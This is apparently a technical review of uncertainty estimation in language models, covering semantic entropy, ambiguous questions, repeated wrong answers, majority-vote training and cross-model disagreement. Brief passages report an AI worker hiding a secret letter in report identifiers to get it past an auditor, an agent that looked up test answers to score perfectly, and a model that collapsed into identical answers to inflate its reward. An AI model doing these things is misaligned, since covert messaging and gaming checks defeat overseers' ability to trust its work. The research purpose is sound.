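| Estimate | TriviaQA (one right answer) | Questions from MAQA | Questions from AmbigQA |
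|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy, Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Mutual information among the three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The AmbigQA scores are higher largely because many of those questions have one dominant answer. On the questions with the most varied answers, many of the estimates ranked the models' knowledge in the wrong order.

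As models got larger, semantic entropy worked better on trivia but worse on questions with several right answers. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, its score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues explain that a small model often doesn't know any of the answers, so it guesses widely, and the variation in its guesses does indicate ignorance. A larger model may vary its answers because it knows several right ones.

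Tomov and colleagues got similar counts from two other large text collections. But it is debatable whether a model should give each answer in proportion to how often Wikipedia mentions it. A model that always answers "oxygen" is never wrong, yet their method gives it an epistemic uncertainty of about 2.2 nats, the same as a model that gives the only right answer to a trivia question a probability of 11%. They found that instruction-tuned models often do settle on one answer, so this definition may partly explain those models' poor scores.

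Other researchers use the spread of annotators' judgements instead. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) does this for labels such as sentiment but keeps the Wikipedia counts for factual questions. The two sources measure different things, because people can disagree about the tone of a review even when none of them is missing any facts.

### Right answers with high uncertainty

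Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) accept any right answer in *Why Don't You Know?*, which avoids the problem of choosing ideal proportions. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. Each set has one question with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one that is missing a detail needed to answer it. For example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" accepts either side. One question with a missing detail asks about the first club to win "all three of those tournaments", where the original question named the three football tournaments.

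They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five instruction-tuned models. Here are the prediction–rejection ratios (PRRs) for semantic entropy, where higher is better:

| Model | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.530 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.392 |
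| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.478 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.389 |
| Average | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |

When a question has several right answers, the model's probability spreads over them. If the model splits its probability equally among N right answers, each gets 1/N, so a right answer looks less certain as N grows. Sampled answers also match each other less often. Goloburda and colleagues found that right answers to such questions had higher uncertainty scores, which overlapped more with the scores of wrong answers.

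The average hides large differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with several right answers, and Qwen2.5 14B did about the same. The large drops were in Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, the two most accurate models. This fits the pattern Tomov and colleagues found across sizes of Gemma, but GPT-4.1's scores are imprecise because it got only 28 of the single-answer questions and 44 of the several-answer questions wrong.

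The problem also affected the confidence that models state when asked. Its average PRR fell from 0.611 to 0.262, the largest drop among the 16 scores. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 0.855 to 0.295.

### Ambiguous questions with low uncertainty

Unclear questions caused the opposite error. The models usually picked one reading and answered it consistently, and their uncertainty scores were lower than those for wrong answers to clear questions. Samples can therefore agree because the model made the same assumption about the question each time.

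The models almost never output a clarifying question. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.5% of the unclear questions, Qwen2.5 14B for 0.7%, and the other three never did. But the prompt required a short answer with no extra text, which discourages clarifying questions, so these rates don't measure how often the models could have detected the ambiguity.

A model can also assign probability to interpretations that rarely appear in its samples. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI models of the time to continue number sequences that fit more than one rule. For example, 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8 if each number doubles, or with 7 if the gaps grow by one. The models were consistent 67–82% of the time on average, and more capable models were more consistent. But they usually still assigned significant token probability to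 other answers, which someone who sees only a few samples could miss.

### Random outcomes with exact probabilities

Researchers can label random outcomes exactly if they simulate them, as Dai and colleagues did for the healthcare company. Their October 2026 benchmark, ProbabilityBench, also covers paper acceptances and a safety audit.

The exact probability in the audit is simple enough to work out by hand. An AI worker gives each report a 16-letter identifier. With probability 1/2, it hides a secret letter at a position that depends on the type of report, and otherwise all 16 letters are random. The auditor knows only that the secret is one of m letters. Suppose the letter at the relevant position is one of those m. If the worker hid the secret, any particular letter in the range has a probability of 1/m of appearing there. If not, its probability is 1/26. Since the two cases were equally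 likely to begin with, the probability that the worker hid the secret is

(1/m) / (1/m + 1/26) = 26 / (26 + m)

For a range of eight letters, such as a to h, this is 0.765. The memo describes the setting but not the rule, so a model has to learn the rule from examples with known outcomes.

Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 such examples for each test case and measured the KL divergence between the probability each model reported and the exact one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was most accurate on paper acceptances, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 was most accurate on the other two tasks. More expensive models didn't consistently report better probabilities.

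More examples sometimes made the estimates worse. For paper acceptances, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had an average divergence of 0.199 nats with no examples and 0.411 with 50. For comparison, reporting 55% when the true chance is 12.3% gives a divergence of 0.40. With 50 examples, Luna did worse than if it had ignored the memos and given every paper the overall acceptance rate of 24.1%. That would score about 0.36, calculated from the entropies that Dai and colleagues report. Jev, a model built to output probabilities instead of text, improved from 0.248 to 0.203.

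Exact labels also expose success that comes from knowing the outcomes. In one experiment, an AI agent with access to the test answers wrote a program to predict defaults. The program looked up the answers, so it scored 100% on correctness labels based on the recorded outcomes. Scored against the true probabilities, its expected accuracy was 96.1%, below the 97.5% that the best possible predictor would achieve from the memos.

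ProbabilityBench tests the probabilities that models report, and Dai and colleagues did not test sampling agreement or ensembles on it. Agreement between reported probabilities would mean something different from agreement between answers. If ten samples all put a company's default risk at 12.3%, the model's estimate is consistent, but whether the company will default is still uncertain. If the samples range from 2% to 60%, the estimate itself is uncertain.

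### Clarifying the question first

If a question is ambiguous, the system can ask the user what it means before drawing samples. Any remaining disagreement would then be more likely to reflect missing knowledge. But users would find it tiresome to clarify every question, so the system first has to detect which ones are ambiguous.

Several methods do this by generating clarified versions of the question and sampling answers to each. They then apply the entropy formula used for ensembles, with clarified versions in place of models. Suppose a model always answers 2013 for the American *Office* but spreads its answers evenly over five dates for the British one, none of them 2013. The pooled answers have an entropy of 1.50 nats. The entropy within each version averages 0.80 nats, which represents missing knowledge, and the remaining 0.69 nats come from the question's two readings.

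Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, show two ways this separation can fail. If the model knows only the American date and gives it for both versions, the pooled entropy is zero and the estimate misses the ambiguity. If two clarifications mean the same thing but the model answers them differently because of their wording, the estimate shows ambiguity that isn't there.

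Their method therefore asks a language model for possible clarifications instead of sampling answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. On three sets of ambiguous and clear inputs, including database requests and questions about images, its average AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.63, compared with 0.61 for methods that also sample answers. It used between a twenty-sixth and a quarter as many output tokens. It is still a weak detector, and a system that relied on it would often ask unnecessary questions and miss ambiguous inputs.

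Even a weak ambiguity signal may help to predict errors. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that error rates rose clearly with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions but changed little with it on ambiguous ones. They trained one error predictor for each kind of question and used a third model to estimate which kind a question was. The table shows PRRs for Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model, when the predictors used different scores:

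| Score and questions | Without ambiguity | With predicted ambiguity | With ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| All six scores, AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| All six scores, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Predicted ambiguity helped semantic entropy more than the actual ambiguity labels did, even though the ambiguity predictor's AUROC was only 0.62 to 0.73. The predictions probably also reflected other signs of error. The gains were small once the predictors used all six scores, and even these may be overestimates because Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their settings on the same data they report for these two datasets. Training also requires labels for both correctness and ambiguity.

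### Questions that clarification can't settle

Clarification doesn't help with the fire triangle, because the question is already clear. One proposed alternative, iterative prompting, adds an earlier answer to the prompt and checks whether the model's response changes. A model that has learned several right answers should be less affected by the addition than one that is guessing. In tests by Tomov and colleagues, iterative prompting worked about as well as semantic entropy, scoring 0.60 against 0.55 for Gemma 3 12B on MAQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found it nearly useless for predicting Qwen3-14B's errors on AmbigQA, with a PRR of 0.014.

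A simpler option is to ask for all the right answers at once. Two samples that both list heat, fuel and oxygen agree, while two that each name one component may not. MAQA uses questions of this kind, and Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that in its results, entropy and agreement remained useful while stated confidence got much worse. Every estimate works less well on long or open-ended lists, where two samples can each leave out different right answers. None of these studies directly compares the two ways of asking, but a user can try asking for the full list without any labels.

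## Why do models repeat the same wrong answer?

Models repeat a wrong answer mainly because they give it a high probability, so independent samples keep producing it. Post-training can raise that probability without making the answer more likely to be true. Why a model gave the wrong answer a high probability in the first place is much less clear. All ten replies about the road from Sweden to Finland could name the same wrong route, and no score based on their agreement would detect the error.

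### Self-consistent errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call repeated wrong answers self-consistent errors. They generate a greedy answer by choosing the most probable token at every step, then draw 15 random samples at a temperature of 0.5. If the greedy answer is wrong and an entailment model finds that all 15 samples mean the same thing, the error is self-consistent. If even one sample differs, the error is inconsistent.

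The sampling temperature affects how many errors meet this definition. Suppose a model gives a one-token wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the right answer 0.2. At temperature 1, the chance that all 15 samples are wrong is about 4%. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and that chance rises to about 40%. An error can therefore count as self-consistent even if the model's original probabilities showed substantial uncertainty.

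Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models from 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and the SciQ science questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of the mistakes. These errors may not occur on the same questions at every model size, since a larger model could correct some of them but start repeating one wrong answer on questions where a smaller model's answers varied.

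They then tested how well several scores could tell each kind of error from right answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, with the range over four models and both sets of questions in brackets:

| Score | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 (0.36–0.54) | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) |
| Token probability | 0.63 (0.46–0.63) | 0.82 (0.65–0.86) |
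| P(True) | 0.63 (0.53–0.75) | 0.76 (0.67–0.85) |
| Classifier on the model's internal state, trained on labels | 0.79 (0.75–0.86) | 0.92 (0.86–0.96) |

The AUROC of 0.46 follows almost entirely from how the group is defined. These errors are in the group because their samples agree, so their semantic entropy will nearly always be zero, the lowest possible value. A right answer with unanimous samples ties with the error, which counts as half a win, and any other right answer has higher entropy than the error, which counts as a loss. The AUROC is then half the share of right answers that are unanimous. It would be 0.46 if 92% of them were, and it could hardly exceed 0.5 for any model. The same selection raises the 0.88, because every inconsistent error had at least one sample that disagreed with the others.

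The other rows are more informative, because nobody used those scores to pick the errors. Token probability is partly tied to the selection, since an answer that turns up 15 times in a row usually has a high probability. But P(True) comes from asking the model a new question about its answer, and the classifier was trained on labels. Both still did worse on self-consistent errors for every model and both sets of questions. When a model repeats a wrong answer, it also tends to rate that answer as true, and its internal state looks more like the one behind a right answer, so a better formula for the spread of its samples would not fix the problem.

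Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found the same kind of error in two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each of 800 finance questions in its original form and in three altered versions. The ten kinds of alteration included paraphrase, translation and reordered options. The models answered wrongly in 8.7% of cases, and 60% of those errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8.

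If one of four answers to a multiple-choice question differs from the rest, the consistency score falls to 0.59, so the question passes the 0.8 threshold only if all four match. Four answers can't produce a score between 0.59 and 1, which also explains why the rate of consistent errors hardly changed when the threshold rose from 0.6 to 1. The paper presents this stability as a sign that the problem is robust. Agreement was still useful, since 5.8% of the high-consistency answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. But most of the errors passed the threshold, because about 90% of all answers did.

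### Stable preferences and other dependence

Samples can agree on a wrong answer in two ways. Each may be an independent draw from probabilities that favour that answer. Or the samples in one batch may be more alike than the model's usual probabilities imply, for instance because they share a prompt that tilts the answer. The vote simulations mentioned earlier, by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the finance study), try to separate these. In full, they work as follows:

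1. Take a run, meaning 32 or 50 samples for one question, in which the most common answer is wrong.
2. Use the other runs of that question to estimate how often the model gives the right answer and each wrong one.
3. Simulate many runs of independent votes with those probabilities, and keep the ones in which the most common answer is wrong.
4. Divide the average simulated agreement by the average observed agreement.

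Mechanical coverage is the simulated agreement divided by the observed agreement. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer B in 90% of samples in every run. Observed and simulated agreement are both 0.9, so coverage is 1, and a stable preference for B explains all of the agreement. Now suppose the model gives B in 90% of samples in half of the runs, and another wrong answer, C, in 90% of samples in the other half. Observed agreement is still 0.9, but B and C each have a probability of 45% when pooled over many runs. Simulated agreement is then only about 0.5, and coverage falls to 0.56. The rest of the observed agreement comes from something that changed between runs.

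Coverage was incomplete for the GPT-4.1 family, especially on AIME. A simpler simulation that spread wrong votes evenly over the wrong options reproduced only 34–55% of that family's agreement, so most wrong votes go to particular favourites. For the five open models (Qwen3.5 9B and 122B, Qwen3.8 27B, and Gemma 4 26B and 31B), coverage was 100–106%. The excess over 100% comes from a known bias in the method, which estimates each preference from only 96 votes and so makes it look more concentrated than it is.

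Difficulty alone doesn't explain the contrast. Qwen3.5 122B was right in 22% of its AIME samples, within the GPT-4.1 family's range of 12–38%, but its coverage was 104%.

Differences between runs are more than enough to account for the gap, so it need not mean that something in GPT-4.1 makes its samples depend on one another. The GPT-4.1 answers came from Ding's audit, whose participants wrote their own prompts, while the open models all answered through one fixed prompt at a temperature of 0.7. Different prompts could shift the preferred answer from run to run, as in the example with B and C. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary between simulated runs, by an amount they fitted to the data, the simulated agreement on AIME was 1.4 to 2.1 times the observed level.

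All the GPT-4.1 answers came from many people's prompts and all the open-model answers from a fixed prompt, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the model or the prompting caused the difference. To find out, someone would have to run GPT-4.1 with the fixed prompt or the open models with many people's prompts.

The same data show that a nearly unanimous answer can change between runs. For GPT-4.1 mini, two runs of the same GPQA question had different majority answers 40% of the time. Even when at least 98% of the samples in one run agreed, the other run had a different majority answer in 17% of cases. Varying the prompt could expose some of these errors, although many of the finance errors persisted after rewording.

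### Where the preference comes from

Tan and colleagues suggest that a model's stable preference for a wrong answer could come from common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later supervised training, but they say they tested neither explanation. The evidence for misconceptions is indirect. Semantic entropy did little better than guessing on *TruthfulQA*, whose questions people often get wrong, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared consistent errors more often than expected by chance. Such misconceptions could explain both findings, but so could misleading questions. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would mean training otherwise identical models with and without a planted falsehood and comparing how often they repeat it.

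A model can also be confidently wrong about something it has learned correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia and search questions that a model answered correctly with greedy decoding and in all five random samples. They then asked the same questions after a different opening text. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students prepare for a test. Some answers became wrong, and the researchers used token probabilities and semantic entropy to measure how certain the model was of these wrong answers.

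In 2024 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 10% to 40% of these errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion version. The two opening texts tended to produce high-certainty errors on the same questions, so these errors were not just noise. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap was 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. These percentages cover only errors on known answers that the researchers induced on purpose, so they don't measure how common such errors are in ordinary use. They show that a confident error doesn't have to come from a false fact in the training data.

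A model's bias toward certain answer positions is easier to test, because researchers can shuffle the options. If a model tends to pick option D regardless of its content, its answer should change when D holds something else. Ding found large changes of this kind in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, so position affected some of their answers. Position does not seem to explain most consistent errors in newer models. In the finance study, consistent errors made up 4.4% of GPT-5.5's answers and 5.3% of Claude Opus 4.5's when only the order of the options changed. When only the reasoning instructions changed, the figures were 4.9% and 5.0%, though that comparison also included questions without options.

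Even for the GPT-4.1 family, a general tendency to choose certain letters explains little of the agreement, which comes mainly from preferences that differ from question to question. When Zhang and colleagues simulated votes using the same average letter preferences for every GPQA question, the simulation reproduced only slightly more agreement than when it spread wrong votes evenly.

Post-training has the best experimental support of the three explanations. In this stage, which follows pretraining, developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks reward. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why post-training could make agreement between samples misleading. Pretraining rewards a model for assigning accurate probabilities to text, which should also make its distribution of answers roughly calibrated, but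 the reinforcement learning used in post-training does not guarantee that calibration.

Suppose a model can't tell the questions in some group apart, and the right answer is A for 60% of them and B for 40%. In pretraining, the average penalty is lowest, at 0.67 nats, if the model gives A a probability of 60%. Raising that to 99% would increase the penalty to 1.85. But if reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.52 for answering A 60% of the time and 0.60 for always answering A. A model that learned to maximise this reward would answer A every time, giving an agreement of 1, and be right 60% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also predicts that chain-of-thought reasoning can harm calibration, because the theory assumes that the model can anticipate its distribution of answers before it writes the first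 token.

Comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions also suggest that post-training contributes to repeated wrong answers. In Simhi and colleagues' experiments with the child's school project, about 20% of the base Mistral 7B's errors had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a certainty of at least 0.9. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) finds that the base version of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, was well calibrated on a single wording of a question. The chat version's answers depended more on the wording, so samples from one wording would miss more of its uncertainty. Lyu and colleagues also found that agreement was less well calibrated in an instruction-tuned Mistral model. Because each pair shares the same pretraining, these comparisons are fairly good natural experiments, but they can't show which step of post-training is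 responsible.

The causes can also work together. Pretraining may put a wrong answer slightly ahead, and post-training may then turn that small lead into near-unanimity.

### When voting lowers accuracy

A vote over many samples converges on the answer the model gives most often, so when that answer is wrong, voting is less accurate than a single sample. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, with only two possible answers, this happens whenever a single sample is right less than half the time.

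Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. The two models, both small and from 2024, gave at least 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7:

| Result | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy of a single sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy of a vote over 64 samples | 36.9% | 31.3% |
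| Majority right when agreement is below 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| Majority right when agreement is 50–75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Majority right when agreement is 75% or more | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average, because the individual gains were larger than the losses. If the right answer is not the model's most common answer, the model gives it at most half the time, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 points. If the right answer is the most common of four options, the model may give it only 30% of the time, and voting can then raise accuracy by 70 points. The largest losses were 47 and 46 points, while some questions gained as much as 66 or 70.

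Suppose a model answers ten questions. On six of them, its most common answer is wrong and only 20% of its samples are right. On the other four, its most common answer is right and 50% of its samples are right. A single sample then scores 32% on average. Voting over many samples gets the six wrong and the four right, which raises the average to 40% but lowers accuracy on the six from 20% to zero. Voting therefore still makes sense for someone who cares about the average score, but someone with a single hard question can't assume that it will help.

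Agreement was a poor guide to which questions would benefit from voting. Bahuguna tried a rule that draws eight samples, accepts the majority answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise votes over 64. With Qwen, the rule needed only about 40 samples on average, but its accuracy was 36.8%, almost the same as always voting over 64, so it did not avoid the harm from voting. Llama's majority answers were right least often when agreement was highest, but that group had only 35 questions, and the model was barely more accurate than random guessing to begin with.

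Bahuguna leaves open why agreement fails on these questions. In the vote simulations, a stable preference for a wrong option is enough to produce high agreement. This partly explains the failure, but not why the preferences are so often wrong here.

### Agreement as a training reward

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding answers that match a known solution. When no solution is known, they can use the majority answer instead. The model might write 32 replies to a problem. Each reply that gives the majority answer gets a reward of 1, even if that answer is wrong, and the others get 0.

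He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out the effect. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If the majority answer has probability p, a complete update would change it to

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous version. The update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, an answer that starts at 45% rises to 62%, 77%, 87% and 93% over four updates. Real training moves only part of the way each time. But as long as the majority answer stays the same and each step raises its probability, that probability approaches 1. The formula is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

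Training a model on its own majority answers can still improve accuracy when most of those answers are right, because a single reply becomes about as accurate as a majority vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 2024 model, this way on three collections of mathematics problems. At its peak, the model's average accuracy on three other sets of competition problems was about double the original model's. With two of the training collections, peak accuracy matched that from training on the true answers.

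When the model trained on DAPO, the third and hardest collection (17,398 problems), its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. It began writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Its reward then jumped, because identical answers always agree. Training longer on one of the easier collections eventually caused a similar collapse.

He and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 2025 model. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training on true answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even after they tuned the settings for stability, accuracy still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

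They also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, using a related reward for replies that the model considers highly probable. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer that the model already favoured, right or wrong. Two other answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong. Yet training on problems where the model's most confident replies were mostly wrong could correct its answers to two other problems. Making the model more decisive helps on problems where its leading answer is already right, even if it became more decisive by training on a wrong answer.

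Training on very few problems is safer for accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME and saw no collapse. They suggest that the model quickly settles on one answer to each problem, so every reply earns the same reward and the model stops learning. Agreement is then close to 1 for both right and wrong answers, so it is no longer useful as an uncertainty score.

On larger collections, early stopping worked well, and labelling just 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to find a good stopping point. Training on a fixed set of majority answers from the original model gave similar gains and was much more stable. The same was true of training on only the third of the problems with the highest initial agreement, which requires no labels. That fits the finding in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the share of wrong majorities rises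 sharply with difficulty. When the majority is wrong, training rewards replies that repeat the wrong answer and gives no reward to right ones, so right answers become rarer in the next round.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that training is also more stable when part of the reward comes from another view of the same data, such as a rephrased question. This should help with errors that depend on the wording, but it would do little about errors like those in the finance study, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 often gave the same wrong answer to every paraphrase.

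## Does comparing different models catch what one model misses?

Comparing models can catch errors that one model repeats in every sample, because another model often answers correctly or gives a different wrong answer. In tests on models from 2024 and 2025, adding other models' answers usually improved error detection, even when the total number of samples stayed the same. But models also share many mistakes, and the most accurate models seem to share more than others.

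### Measuring disagreement between models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use two kinds of similarity. Self-similarity is the average similarity among a model's own answers to a question. Cross-model similarity is the average similarity between its answers and those of other models. They give three scores, the first of which is the average pairwise dissimilarity described earlier:

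within-model dissimilarity = 1 − self-similarity

cross-model dissimilarity = 1 − cross-model similarity

epistemic term = self-similarity − cross-model similarity

Suppose a model's replies about the road from Sweden to Finland all name the same route, but other models mostly name different ones. The model looks confident because its within-model dissimilarity is only 0.05. Cross-model dissimilarity is 0.60, and subtracting the within-model value gives an epistemic term of 0.55.

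Hamidieh and colleagues call within-model dissimilarity aleatoric uncertainty and add the epistemic term to get total uncertainty. Self-similarity cancels in the sum, so the total equals the cross-model dissimilarity (0.05 aleatoric + 0.55 epistemic = 0.60). The names are loose, because a model's scattered guesses about a fact it never learned also count as aleatoric. The epistemic term measures distance from the truth only if the other models' pooled answers match the true distribution of answers.

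| Case | Within-model dissimilarity | Epistemic term | Cross-model dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats one answer, and other models differ | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Every model's answers scatter | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Every model repeats the same answer | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The epistemic term alone would miss the scattered answers in the middle row. On TriviaQA its AUROC was only 0.60, compared with 0.77 for within-model dissimilarity and 0.82 for the total. If the shared answer in the bottom row is wrong, none of the three scores will show it.

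### Results on ten tasks

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models from 2024, each from a different company and with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They used 100 questions from each of ten tasks. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five. The table gives the average AUROC for seven of the tasks:

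| Task | Within-model dissimilarity | Cross-model dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation about a text) | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| German-to-English translation | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Grade-school maths problems | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| *TruthfulQA* (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.56 |

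The gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.13 on translation. The HotpotQA result is more reliable because the models made only three to nine mistakes each on translation, where they got 91–97% right. On HotpotQA, the models answered about 63% of the questions correctly. Refusing to answer the 20% of questions with the highest within-model dissimilarity raised accuracy on the rest to 66%, and using cross-model dissimilarity instead raised it to 69%.

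The method also helped two larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 0.53 to 0.58, which is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Two further results suggest that the other models added information that more samples from one model could not. On TriviaQA, one answer from each of five models gave AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the model being tested, while twenty answers from the tested model alone gave 0.71 to 0.84. Hamidieh and colleagues also looked at the 5% of answers with the lowest within-model dissimilarity, where the models seemed most certain. Wrong answers in this group had a clearly higher epistemic term than right ones, so comparing models picked up confident errors that sampling misses.

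Disagreement between models is most informative when a question has one right answer that all models phrase similarly. Models that answer correctly then agree, while the others tend to make different mistakes. If a question has many right answers, two correct models can still disagree, just as two samples can. Across the tasks, the epistemic term worked better the more the models succeeded on the same questions (a correlation of 0.72) and worse the more they succeeded on different ones (−0.72).

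XSum is a partial exception. A news story has many good summaries, but the average score still rose by about 0.1. The gain came from models whose within-model scores were poor. Mistral's AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.73, while that of Qwen2.5, the most accurate of the five on this task, fell slightly. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gain on TruthfulQA to the variety of valid answers. Misconceptions that all five models learned would also keep the gain small.

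The choice of similarity measure matters more between models than within one. The main tests measured similarity with sentence embeddings, which partly reflect wording. Replacing them with an entailment model raised the average cross-model AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.82 to 0.86, while the within-model figure stayed at 0.77. This is probably because different models word the same answer differently, which can lower embedding similarity even when the models agree.

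### How often do models share errors?

Estimates of how often models make the same mistake vary widely. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average.

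The figures answer different questions, and both could be true of the same two models. Suppose model A repeats a wrong answer on 100 questions:

| What model B does on those questions | Number |
|---|---|
| Gives the right answer | 60 |
| Gives a different wrong answer | 16 |
| Gives A's wrong answer, but not in every sample | 14 |
| Gives A's wrong answer in every sample | 10 |

The measure used by Tan and colleagues, the share of A's repeated errors that B also repeats every time, would be 10%. Agreement when both err would be 60%, because B gives A's answer on 24 of the 40 questions that both get wrong. Comparing one answer from each model would miss those 24 errors and catch the other 76.

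The types of question also differ. Tan and colleagues used free-text answers, whereas the HELM questions have only three wrong options, so two models that chose among them at random would agree 33% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found 42% agreement among 349 models, where random choice would give 13% because most questions have ten options. Agreement was therefore well above chance on both leaderboards.

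A very attractive wrong option can raise agreement further. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But models don't always agree, even when all of them are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 ten-option questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Across these questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer was spread fairly evenly from about 23%, the level expected by chance, to 100%.

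With more than two models, knowing how often each pair is wrong together doesn't tell you how often all of them are. For example, two groups of three models might each answer four questions. In the first group, each of the first three questions is missed by a different model, and all three models miss the last. In the second group, each of the first three questions is missed by a different pair, and no model misses the last. In both groups, every model is wrong twice and every pair is wrong together once, but all three models are wrong together on one question in the first group and on none in the second.

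*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) measured this joint failure rate for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. On graduate science questions with free-text answers, the joint failure rate was 12.7%. The models can all agree on a wrong answer only if all of them are wrong, so these rates are upper limits on how often all 67 would give the same wrong answer. The limit would be higher for a user who compares only two or three of the models.

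### Do more capable models make more similar mistakes?

Several studies have found that more accurate models are more likely to make the same errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. If each model were one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be about 74%. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, while sharing a company added 7 and sharing a base architecture added 8.

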